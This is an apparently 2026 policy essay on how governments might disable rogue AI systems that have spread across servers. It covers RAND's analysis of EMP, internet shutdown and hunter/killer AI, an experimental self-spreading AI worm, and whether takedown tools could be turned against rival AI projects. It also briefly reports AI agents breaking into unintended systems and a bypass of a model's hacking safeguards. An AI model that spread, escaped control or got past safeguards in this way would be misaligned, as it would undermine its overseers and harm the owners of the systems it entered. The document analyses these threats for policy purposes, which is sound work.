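A system may also spread well beyond one host without reaching the whole world. LB.ua's *Японія виявила близько тисячі серверів які могли використовувати для кібератак* (2026), citing the news agency Kyodo, reports that a Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers probably used for AI-assisted attacks in various countries. Investigators were tracking between 600 and 700 of them. Most of the servers held AI tools, including one for testing whether intruders can get into a system.

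This appears to be the work of human attackers, and an analyst at Japan's computer emergency centre said that the use of AI in such attacks was still at an early stage. The investigation began only in early October, and by mid-November investigators working with foreign security companies had found these servers, which suggests that mapping a large network can be feasible. Disabling it by hacking would mean entering hundreds of machines under many legal systems, unless a few controllers directed them all.

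An AI worm might have weak points, but only temporarily. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 computers. An open-weight model planned a separate attack for each target. In seven days the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Infected machines with suitable graphics chips ran the model, and weaker ones, such as smart devices, sent requests to those machines.

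Disabling the machines with the chips would leave the weaker ones without instructions. But the worm installs the model again on each suitable machine it captures, so Guan and colleagues conclude that removing any single point would not stop it. The researchers had put known weaknesses into the network, so a well-kept company network would probably slow the worm down. They also chose not to make the worm hide, though a criminal would.

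Gruetzemacher expects most incidents to involve either one data centre or a great many, because a system that can reach a second site will probably reach far more than two or three. If he is right, a government may have very little time in which attacking individual hosts is worthwhile.

### RAND's study of a worldwide system

The most detailed public analysis of how to disable a system that has already spread around the world is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It examines electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) quotes Vermeer as saying that people proposed such "wild options" without asking whether they would work.

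Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI is worldwide or soon will be, and that the authorities have already established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and the continuity of the US government. The study considers only options that could have global reach and that the United States could conceivably use alone at short notice. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against such a system.

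That conclusion does not settle whether hacking could stop a system on one foreign host, so neither critics nor supporters of offensive tools can cite Vermeer's study as evidence on that question. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, and any plan that would begin with lengthy talks between governments. He also left out deterring or persuading the AI. He says the excluded strategies are probably critical parts of an overall response.

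People disagree about how soon a worldwide system could appear. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replies that the agents in the summer's incidents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Both may be right, since agents that follow their training can still spread if nobody contains them. Neither has shown that a worldwide system could survive without human help.

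#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere produces a fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The field on the ground can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger bomb doesn't raise it much further. Across one centimetre of wire, that gives:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

An electromagnetic pulse with a field of about 500 volts per centimetre may be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, to about 50 volts per centimetre. Large data centres may well have similar protection, so the most important machines could survive. The electricity grid would probably be damaged more because its wires are very long.

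Each burst also covers less ground than people often assume. The pulse can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive a field above 75% of the peak. As an extreme example, Vermeer considers covering a tenth of the Earth's land:

150 million km² × 10% = 15 million km²

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per burst = 150 bursts

The contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

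A nuclear electromagnetic pulse attack would make sense only if there were enough warheads and rockets, and if the pulses damaged enough of the right equipment. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, and an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover faster than a country without electricity. Nuclear-armed states would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look like a first strike, and the risk that they would retaliate seems enough by itself to rule the option out. If the target were only a few data centres, the attack would need far fewer bursts, but Vermeer points out that cutting their power would probably be better.

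#### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. One method is to disrupt routing, the process by which networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If nearly all the largest carriers withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these carriers are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would have to gain control of foreign companies at the same time. Automatic monitoring might also restore the routes.

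The system that translates website names into numerical addresses offers more leverage, and Vermeer considers it the easier target. It relies on 13 root name servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many networks keep their own copies of the root file. Even if the root servers were disabled, most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for human convenience.

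Physical disconnection would be more robust but much harder. More than 1,000 internet exchange points connect at least two networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Private cables, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

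All these methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it without using the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on, while copies of the AI could keep running wherever they were. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a system, although the system would probably keep spreading. A country that had rehearsed isolating its own networks could isolate them without entering anyone else's.

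### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or internet shutdowns, though he calls the tools highly speculative. He describes two kinds, both of which would spread from machine to machine.

Vermeer credits the idea of "digital vermin" to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI uses and consume the computing power it needs, much as an invasive pest eats another species' food. They would need advanced offensive cyber capabilities to enter new systems and stay there, and would have to modify themselves well enough to survive in unfamiliar systems and resist the AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer would ideally add a built-in kill switch to shut the programs down after the crisis, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

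A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue system and remove it from each infected machine. It too would need offensive cyber capabilities, enough skill to beat an adversary that adapts, and either human control or goals that reliably match ours. Vermeer warns that it may be impossible to combine that skill with that control or match in goals, because a tool that has to wait for human permission could lose to a rogue system that acts without it.

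The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered machines. This could make up for some of the restrictions on the hunter. It might also allow a safer design, in which the hunter plans on its owner's machines and sends out only simple programs with fixed abilities. But those programs would need a connection to those machines, so shutting down the internet would disable them too. Vermeer suggests using the AI tools first and shutting down the internet afterwards, which avoids this conflict only if the tools have finished by then.

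Central control creates another weakness. *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (2021) points out that if one agent commands all the defensive worms, an attacker who captures that agent may be able to use the worms. Independent worms are harder to capture in this way, but also harder to recall because no single agent can order them to stop.

Even a hunter/killer AI that followed its instructions would make mistakes. Many companies lawfully run the same open-weight models that criminals use, so finding the weights on a machine does not show that the system is rogue. If the AI inspected a million lawful installations and misjudged one in a thousand, it would delete 1,000 of them. Asking every owner first would sacrifice the speed that justified building it. In 2024, a faulty update from a single cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals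 worldwide, according to Business Standard. That company's customers had chosen to install its software, whereas a hunter/killer AI would change computers without their owners' consent and might rewrite its own methods as it went.

Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" among the responses to his least severe class of incidents, but in a footnote he puts Vermeer's AI tools in the next class up, alongside network shutdowns. The higher class fits them much better, because a government that released a self-spreading hacking tool around the world would enter computers in almost every country, including its rivals.

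### The Welchia worm

Someone has already released a counter-worm outside a laboratory. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later an unidentified author released Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw and others. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the machine. It was also programmed to remove itself in 2004.

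Welchia cleaned and repaired some computers, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and a large internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Many administrators found it at least as troublesome as Blaster. The worm did roughly what its author intended. The harm came from its spreading, which any counter-worm has to do, rather than from a malicious payload or a failed off switch.

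Welchia would be a predator and Blaster its prey in the terminology of *Encounter-based worms* (2007). A predator can terminate its prey on an infected machine, and it can "vaccinate" a healthy machine by entering first and applying a fix. Vaccination made sense against Blaster, which depended on one flaw. It would work less well against the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which looks for a new way in when an attack fails. That worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended.

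A counter-worm that gives device owners time to act would protect fewer machines than one that acts immediately. *Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) models a "white worm" that enters a device and lies dormant until the owner updates the software or the worm activates itself. The malicious worm can still compromise the device during this delay. An emergency would pressure a government to eliminate the delay.

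Military researchers have proposed avoiding the problem by limiting where a defensive program may go. The *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) notes that experts had already considered and rejected "good viruses". The agent it proposes would copy itself only under explicit conditions, onto authorised and cooperative machines. Allied governments could agree in advance to let such an agent clean their networks. This would allow a fast response across borders without hacking anyone, but it would not reach a system in a data centre whose owner had not agreed.

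## Which parts of a takedown tool would also work against a rival's AI project

A defensive program that runs only on machines whose owners have accepted it doesn't threaten a rival, because the rival won't accept it. The remaining cases call for tools that work without the owner's consent, and some parts of those tools would threaten a rival national project more than others. A takedown needs a way to find the hardware, access to the host, an exploit, a payload, a means of control and recall, and a way to check the result. Each part can be judged by whether it works only with the host's consent, whether its builders can limit it to one target, and what it would do to a rival's cluster.

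### A rented server and a guarded cluster

Suppose a government has two targets, a rogue agent and a rival state's training cluster. The agent runs a trillion-parameter model on two rented eight-chip servers in a third country and attacks its victims over the internet. The host rents machines to anyone who pays and refuses to switch the agent off. The rival's cluster has guards, vetted staff and no outside customers.

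For a sense of scale, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives estimates for Project Rainier, an American site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. It has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. Compared with the rogue agent's 16 chips and roughly 20 kilowatts, that is:

471,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 29,000 times as many chips

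751,000 kilowatts ÷ 20 kilowatts ≈ 38,000 times as much power

Finding a rogue agent may take most of the effort in a takedown. A rival's large training cluster doesn't have to be found, because it is at a fixed, known address. An attacker would instead need a map of its internal network, showing which machines schedule the training runs and which store the saved weights. Tools for tracing rogue agents don't provide that map.

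A commercial host also has a sign-up page, a control panel and a support desk that anyone can reach, and a government can become a customer under a false name. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers, which are sealed-off compartments on a shared machine. A customer's program could use the flaw to break out of its container and take over the whole machine. A government that rented space from the rogue agent's host could use a flaw like that as a first step towards the agent's servers. The same exploit would be nearly useless against the guarded cluster unless somebody had already got inside, because an intruder can't pose as a customer there.

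Some software flaws could work against both a rogue AI agent and a rival's AI project. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff operate the server remotely even when it is switched off. In 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software from the company AMI that let an attacker bypass the login, then install malicious software or leave the server unusable. An exploit for this flaw would work on the agent's servers and the rival's if both ran unpatched versions of the software. But a well-run site keeps these controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach, so the attacker would need different access for each target even with the same exploit.

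A rough calculation shows how much a shared exploit might matter. Suppose an intruder has to pass four barriers to reach the machines that run the guarded cluster, with an independent 30% chance at each. An exploit that removes one barrier changes the odds of success as follows:

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% without it

0.3³ = 2.7% with it

The chance of success more than triples, but the attempt still fails about 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a patient intelligence service would try more than once.

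A rogue AI agent and a rival's AI project can both run in commercial data centers. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. If a rival state backed a project like that, a tool built to reach a rogue agent at a commercial host would probably reach the project too.

### What the payload would do to each target

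Stopping the program that runs the model would at least interrupt the rogue agent's attacks, but operators of a large training cluster deal with such interruptions every day. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days:

419 ÷ 54 ≈ 7.8 a day

Killing a training run once does little harm, because training runs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints and resume from the latest one. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, a payload that kills it once sets the staff back half an hour on average, plus the time to restart. To do serious harm, the payload would have to stay hidden and strike repeatedly. If it killed the run 50 minutes after every restart, the run would never reach the next hourly checkpoint unless the staff started saving more often.

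Erasing weights could set the rogue agent back badly if it has no other copy. A national project would almost certainly keep backups, some offline, so the attacker would have to find those too. Permanently disabling the servers works on both targets, but a rival could lose thousands of machines, compared with the rogue agent's two, if the payload spread through the cluster's management network.

The "digital vermin" that Vermeer discusses would use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, but they would hurt a training cluster more than the rogue AI. Chips in a large training run usually have to finish each step together, so one slow server can hold back all the others. A rogue AI that has finished training needs only a couple of servers and could move to new ones. Cluster staff look for slow machines and take them out of the run, so the vermin would have to keep moving to other machines.

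Other payloads are useful only against a project that is still training its models. Help Net Security reports on research that found an attacker needs a nearly constant number of corrupted samples to poison a large language model, however much data it trains on. Poisoning could therefore be a way to sabotage a rival with little effort. It can't affect a rogue agent whose model has already finished training, so a request for that ability must have a purpose other than stopping rogue agents.

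The data-centre equipment around the chips is another target. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have built a model of how competing countries might degrade each other's AI capability, and Help Net Security lists attacks on cooling and power controls among the methods. Racks drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, so a large cluster is vulnerable to a cooling failure. Attacking the cooling at a commercial host might stop the rogue agent, but it would also cut off service to the host's other customers. The model is qualitative and does not estimate how well these attacks would work.

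### Control, recall and checking

A rogue agent needs the internet to reach its victims, so a government that has entered its servers can use that connection to send its tool new instructions or call off the operation, though the agent or the host might cut the connection. A rival's guarded cluster may have no connection to outside networks. A tool that gets in, perhaps on a contractor's laptop, would then have to carry its instructions with it, and the government may be unable to recall it.

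Tools for reaching isolated ("air-gapped") networks are a fairly good sign that a programme is meant for targets other than rogue AI. A rogue system could leave a copy in such a network, but that copy couldn't attack anyone outside until somebody connected it. The main exception is a foreign laboratory that has lost control of a system in its own building.

It is also easier to check whether a takedown worked against a rogue agent than against a rival's project, because the agent's victims can report whether the attacks have stopped. They can't tell whether the weights have been deleted or the agent has only paused, so a government may want to keep monitoring from inside the host's network. The same continued access inside a rival's cluster would be espionage, and a program that can confirm a file was deleted can usually read other files too.

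| Part | Works only with the host's consent? | Can its builders tie it to one target? | Effect on a rival's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hardware | No, but the host's customer records make it much faster | No, because tracing methods are general | Very little, since the site is already known |
| Access to the host | No, but a willing host can simply open an account | Yes, if it is a password or foothold at one site | None, unless the rival uses the same host |
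| Exploit | No, and a willing host makes it unnecessary | No, it works wherever the flaw exists | Could give entry if the cluster has the same flaw and the intruder can reach it |
| Payload | No, but a willing host can use ordinary commands instead | Yes, if the target has stable, distinctive features | Anything from half an hour's lost work to ruined hardware |
| Control and recall | No, but a willing host can provide a reliable connection | Yes, if the program accepts orders for one operation only | Makes an attack more precise, but may fail on an isolated network |
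| Checking the result | No, but a willing host can look for itself | Only as far as the access is limited to one site | Could give a lasting view of the rival's research |

### What Stuxnet's builders could and couldn't limit

Stuxnet, a computer worm, is the best evidence that a payload can be tied to one target. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The worm spread between Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks, using four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

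Stuxnet searched each computer it infected for Siemens software that programs industrial controllers. One of its two attack routines changed motor speeds only if a controller ran at least 33 motor drives from two particular manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, at speeds typical of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

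The security firm Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with the Stuxnet worm by the end of September 2010, about 40% of them outside Iran. Its builders had tried to limit its spread by having each infected USB stick infect only three computers and setting the worm to stop spreading in June 2012. It still reached companies with no part in Iran's nuclear programme, though nobody has confirmed damage to industrial equipment at other sites. Within weeks of its discovery, other people were using one of the same Windows flaws in their own malware.

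Stuxnet's payload was selective, but its exploits worked on almost any Windows computer of the time. A takedown tool could also combine a selective payload with widely usable exploits, but its payload would be harder to restrict. Natanz had an unusual arrangement of machinery that stayed the same for months, whereas AI servers look much alike everywhere. The rogue agent's servers differ from others mainly in who rents them and which model they run.

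A payload could check the model by computing a fingerprint, a short number derived from the weights file, and comparing it with the developer's. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so criminals could defeat the check by training the model a little further. With an open-weight model, the fingerprint would also match every unaltered lawful copy. Also checking the customer's account number or the server's serial number would protect those copies, if investigators knew which account or server the agent was using.

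Encryption can restrict a takedown tool more tightly to its intended target. Gauss, a spying program that the security firm Kaspersky found in 2012, carried a payload encrypted with a key derived from the settings of the intended computer. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't decrypt it and asked the public for help. A takedown payload built this way would stay encrypted on a rival's cluster.

However, each of these methods restricts only one copy of the payload. An agency that owns the source code can enter a different target in the next copy. It would still have to learn the details of the rival's machines, which may be difficult, but the restriction would not stop it. These restrictions are therefore good at protecting bystanders from a particular operation, but much worse at protecting a rival from the agency that built the tool.

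### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army wants to combine several of these parts in one autonomous tool. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for AI agents that move through computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, a question-and-answer document for contractors describes the programme as mainly for offensive missions and defines neutralising a target as disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system.

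The programme is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports from public records that companies submitted 65 white papers and five of them gave presentations in October. The command's technology centre and a non-profit partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, chose one bid on 8 October without naming the company. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow. Slides from a June event gave a prototype date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If the work takes six months and started only after the October selection, the prototype will not be ready until about April 2027.

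The published requirements call for light, stealthy agents that copy themselves and work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems". In one example from the slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. The agents should report back as little as possible and hide any necessary transmissions. When they finish, they should delete themselves, ideally before the victim notices. Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what the agents attack and where.

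None of these requirements is specific to rogue AI deployments. A tool that works on cloud systems could be used against a rogue agent on rented servers, but the ability to work on air-gapped systems is much more useful against a state's protected network. ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore fairly good evidence that the Army wants autonomous tools to use against adversaries, but weak evidence that it is preparing for rogue AI.

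A tool for attacking a rival's AI project would share some requirements with a hunter/killer AI, the self-spreading program that Vermeer imagines removing a rogue system from infected machines. Both would enter computers without the owners' consent, copy themselves and choose their own routes, and both would have to act quickly with little human help.

A tool for taking down rogue AI differs from one for sabotaging a rival's project mostly in how it identifies targets and what it reports afterwards. A hunter/killer AI has to distinguish rogue copies of a model from lawful ones, and its opponent can adapt, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's operators may be able to specify a target in advance. After an attack, a sabotage agent that deletes itself and reports little helps to conceal who sent it. A government clearing a rogue system from thousands of machines needs a reliable record of which machines are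 clean and where copies remain.

The Army requires its tool to "operate with minimal human oversight", which gives up much of the human control that Vermeer considers one way to keep a hunter/killer AI safe. The published requirements don't specify a replacement for that control. A hunter/killer AI that could already spread itself and delete software would need little more than a new trigger and quieter reporting to become something close to ECHOTRIBBLE.

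Critics of the programme worry about what the agents might damage on the way to their targets. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, head of the AI security firm Abundant, asking whether an agent might pass through an American water utility where an adversary has placed its control servers and "take that down too". A takedown tool would pose the same risk to bystanders' systems, such as the hijacked application that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

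William Marcellino, who studies military uses of AI at RAND, argues that public AI technology lacks the broad knowledge a young marine uses to decide when not to shoot. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is unsurprising, but the summer's break-ins support his point that AI systems attack unintended targets.

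Army Cyber Command did not respond to Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, had spoken about AI agents in general a week before Biddle's report. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes him saying "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he says the command has not let agents take on risk by themselves. These statements describe current practice, so they don't contradict plans for a more autonomous tool. Eubank also said the command would gradually give agents more autonomy as they proved themselves.

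### The best case for separability

Tools that rely on consent, such as AI companies' own shutdown systems, are the easiest to separate from tools that would work against a rival, because they need neither an exploit nor hidden access. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* describes a defensive programme of this kind, in which Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology will develop an AI platform to defend the Army's own networks, under a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million. A government could build many such tools without threatening any foreign laboratory. But they don't work in the remaining cases abroad, where the host refuses consent.

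Supporters have a better argument for those cases, which is that a rogue system that spreads by breaking into machines will tend to end up on weakly defended ones. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, as saying that vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI "can accidentally discover them". If a rogue agent gets in through a well-known flaw, a government may be able to follow it through the same flaw. The staff of a guarded cluster will probably have fixed that flaw already, so the tool would add little against a rival.

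A takedown that relies on a published flaw works only while the target machine remains unpatched. Criminals sometimes patch a machine after hijacking it to keep other criminals out, and a capable AI agent could do the same. Rented servers may also be better defended than hijacked ones. A government that planned to use only published flaws would therefore be unable to disable some rogue systems, but it would pose less of a threat to rivals.

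Differences in hardware may also limit a tool's use against a rival. China has pressed its companies to buy domestic chips, including Huawei's, which use different software from Nvidia's. A system that escaped from an American laboratory would often need Nvidia hardware, so an exploit for Nvidia's software might work against it but not against a Chinese national project that had switched to Huawei. This protection is partial because servers with different AI chips can share an operating system or management software.

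Access also expires. If a government enters a host after the crisis begins and removes its tools afterwards, it has no foothold left to use later. Even access that it keeps will decay. But an agency with a permanent mission to be ready would keep replacing the access it lost, so the capability as a whole could outlast any single entry point.

Finally, supporters can point out that powerful states have other ways to attack a rival's AI project. *FT*, Mail.ru's Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, says the Pentagon plans AI tools to find weaknesses in the power grids, utilities and sensitive networks of China and other adversaries. Physical attack is also possible, and Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. If a state can already black out or bomb a rival's cluster, a tool for entering rented servers may not add much danger.

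Grid attacks and missiles can reach a rival's large cluster because its location is known, but they are little use for singling out one rogue customer among hundreds in a foreign data centre. A tool that could do that might be useful without making a rival's cluster much easier to attack. This partly answers the objection that a tool too weak to add danger must also be too weak to add useful capability. But a blackout or missile strike is obvious and harms many other people. An intrusion into the cluster's management software could be quieter and more selective, and a government might be more willing to try it.

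### The best case against separability

The strongest technical objection is that the most valuable exploits, those for software that nearly every data centre uses, are also the least selective. The AMI controller flaw is an example. Such an exploit might fail against a guarded cluster because the intruder can't reach the controllers, but that protection comes from the rival's defences, not the tool, and it disappears if a contractor connects a compromised laptop.

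Recent attacks also suggest access tools are easy to reuse. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI to automate intrusions, from finding weak points to removing data. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says intruders using it sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, and that Microsoft reported one China-aligned group using it against hundreds of organisations. The *New York Times* has linked it to suspected intrusions into FBI and Agriculture Department systems.

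The evidence about the agencies is less firm than the evidence about the companies. The FBI's public alert did not connect ARTEX to the breaches, and China denies responsibility. Still, these cases show that attackers can direct one tool at many networks without rebuilding it each time, which makes it hard to believe that the access part could be technically limited to certain targets. They do not show that the tool could enter a carefully isolated training cluster.

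Prepositioning is the other serious problem for supporters. Intruders usually install a small program that gives them access and send the payload later. Until then, the program looks the same whether its owner plans to spy, stop a rogue agent or wreck the cluster, and the owner can change plans without changing the code. The program's location may hint at its purpose, since a foothold at a host popular with criminals is easier to explain than one inside a national laboratory. But the location reveals very little if it is a large commercial data centre that serves criminals, ordinary companies and a state-backed AI project.

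The table doesn't include the people who use the tools, but their skills may be the hardest part to limit to rogue AI systems. A team that regularly breaks into foreign data centres gets better at it, and learns how AI servers are managed and where operators make mistakes. Much of that knowledge would also help against a rival's AI project, and a fingerprint check or expiry date can't remove it.

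Supporters have the stronger case that methods for finding hardware and payloads that only stop a program would be of little use against a rival, because the rival's site is already known and its staff can restart a training run. They are also right about access that a government gains at a commercial host after a crisis begins, unless the rival rents machines there too. Critics have the stronger case that exploits for widely shared software and access gained in advance would work against a rival. For control and checking, the threat depends on the method. A recall channel and reports from victims pose little threat to a rival, but a tool that works unsupervised in an isolated network, or stays behind to watch, poses a considerable threat.

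If a foreign state has lost control of an AI system in its own guarded laboratory and denies it, the rogue system and the state's AI project are in the same place. Any tool that could stop the system without the state's consent could also be used against the laboratory's other work. The two uses are therefore almost impossible to separate in the case where a mistake would be most dangerous.

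## How a takedown capability could come to be used against rivals

A government would find it easier to decide to use a takedown tool against a rival's AI project if its strategists already recommended sabotaging rivals, as some prominent American strategists do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will disable any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner lasting dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

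The argument begins with a state that races to build AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Everyone is in danger if the state loses control of the AI, and the state may be able to dominate everyone else if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and may decide not to race.

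The possible attacks form a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

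A payload that erases weights would probably count as an overt cyberattack on this ladder if the server belonged to a rival's project.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to use missiles. They point out that training runs often turn out unpredictably even without bugs, which would help hide sabotage. They consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a well-defined technical problem, but they consider setting thresholds for using them and signalling intent open-ended. A government that followed this advice would probably have the weapons well before it agreed with anyone on when to use them.

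The doctrine could also include a tool designed to disable escaped AI, since loss of control is one of its two grounds for sabotage. But the doctrine would allow an attack before any loss of control, based only on a rival's belief about the risk. A state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the theory. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first, in response to research progress that outsiders can barely see. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar objections in 2025 and worried that such threats would be destabilising. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the emergency-shutdown proposal of July 2025, argued that MAIM needs red lines early enough that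 rivals can see a project cross them and still have time to stop it.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that the nuclear parallel was loose, that states could make the red lines clearer, and that the alternatives to deterrence were worse. The original paper also suggests that rivals could prevent misunderstandings by spelling out the escalation ladder to each other and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. These measures would help, but a state that has just found saboteurs in its network is unlikely to agree to inspections.

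Mueller has since co-written *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces. The strategy isn't meant to restrict progress towards advanced AI and doesn't depend on threatening rivals' projects, so it has no obvious need for sabotage tools.

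MAIM is a proposal by three private individuals, and it isn't evidence that any government is preparing to attack rivals' AI systems. But it gives an agency that already has a takedown tool a respectable argument for using that tool against rivals too.

### How far "rogue" can stretch

Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, so "rogue" already covers some governments. American agencies have since adopted a much narrower term, "control incident". On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that these practices count an event as a control incident only if an agent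 takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator has set.

By that definition, a rival's national project isn't rogue as long as it obeys its operators, even if its purpose is alarming. But neither is a criminal's AI system that follows the criminal's instructions. A takedown agency would want to act against criminals too, so it would need a broader definition, perhaps one based on harm. A rival's military AI could then count as rogue unless the definition explicitly excluded states' systems.

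### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an emergency power against lawful AI systems when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with extra safeguards to stop customers from misusing its hacking skills. Nobody claimed that either model had escaped, so the episode is better evidence of how officials use such powers than of how they apply the word "rogue".

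The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It banned access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company complied within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

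David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a very different account. He said a trusted partner had shown how the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Outsiders can't tell which account of the danger is right, because neither side has published the full evidence.

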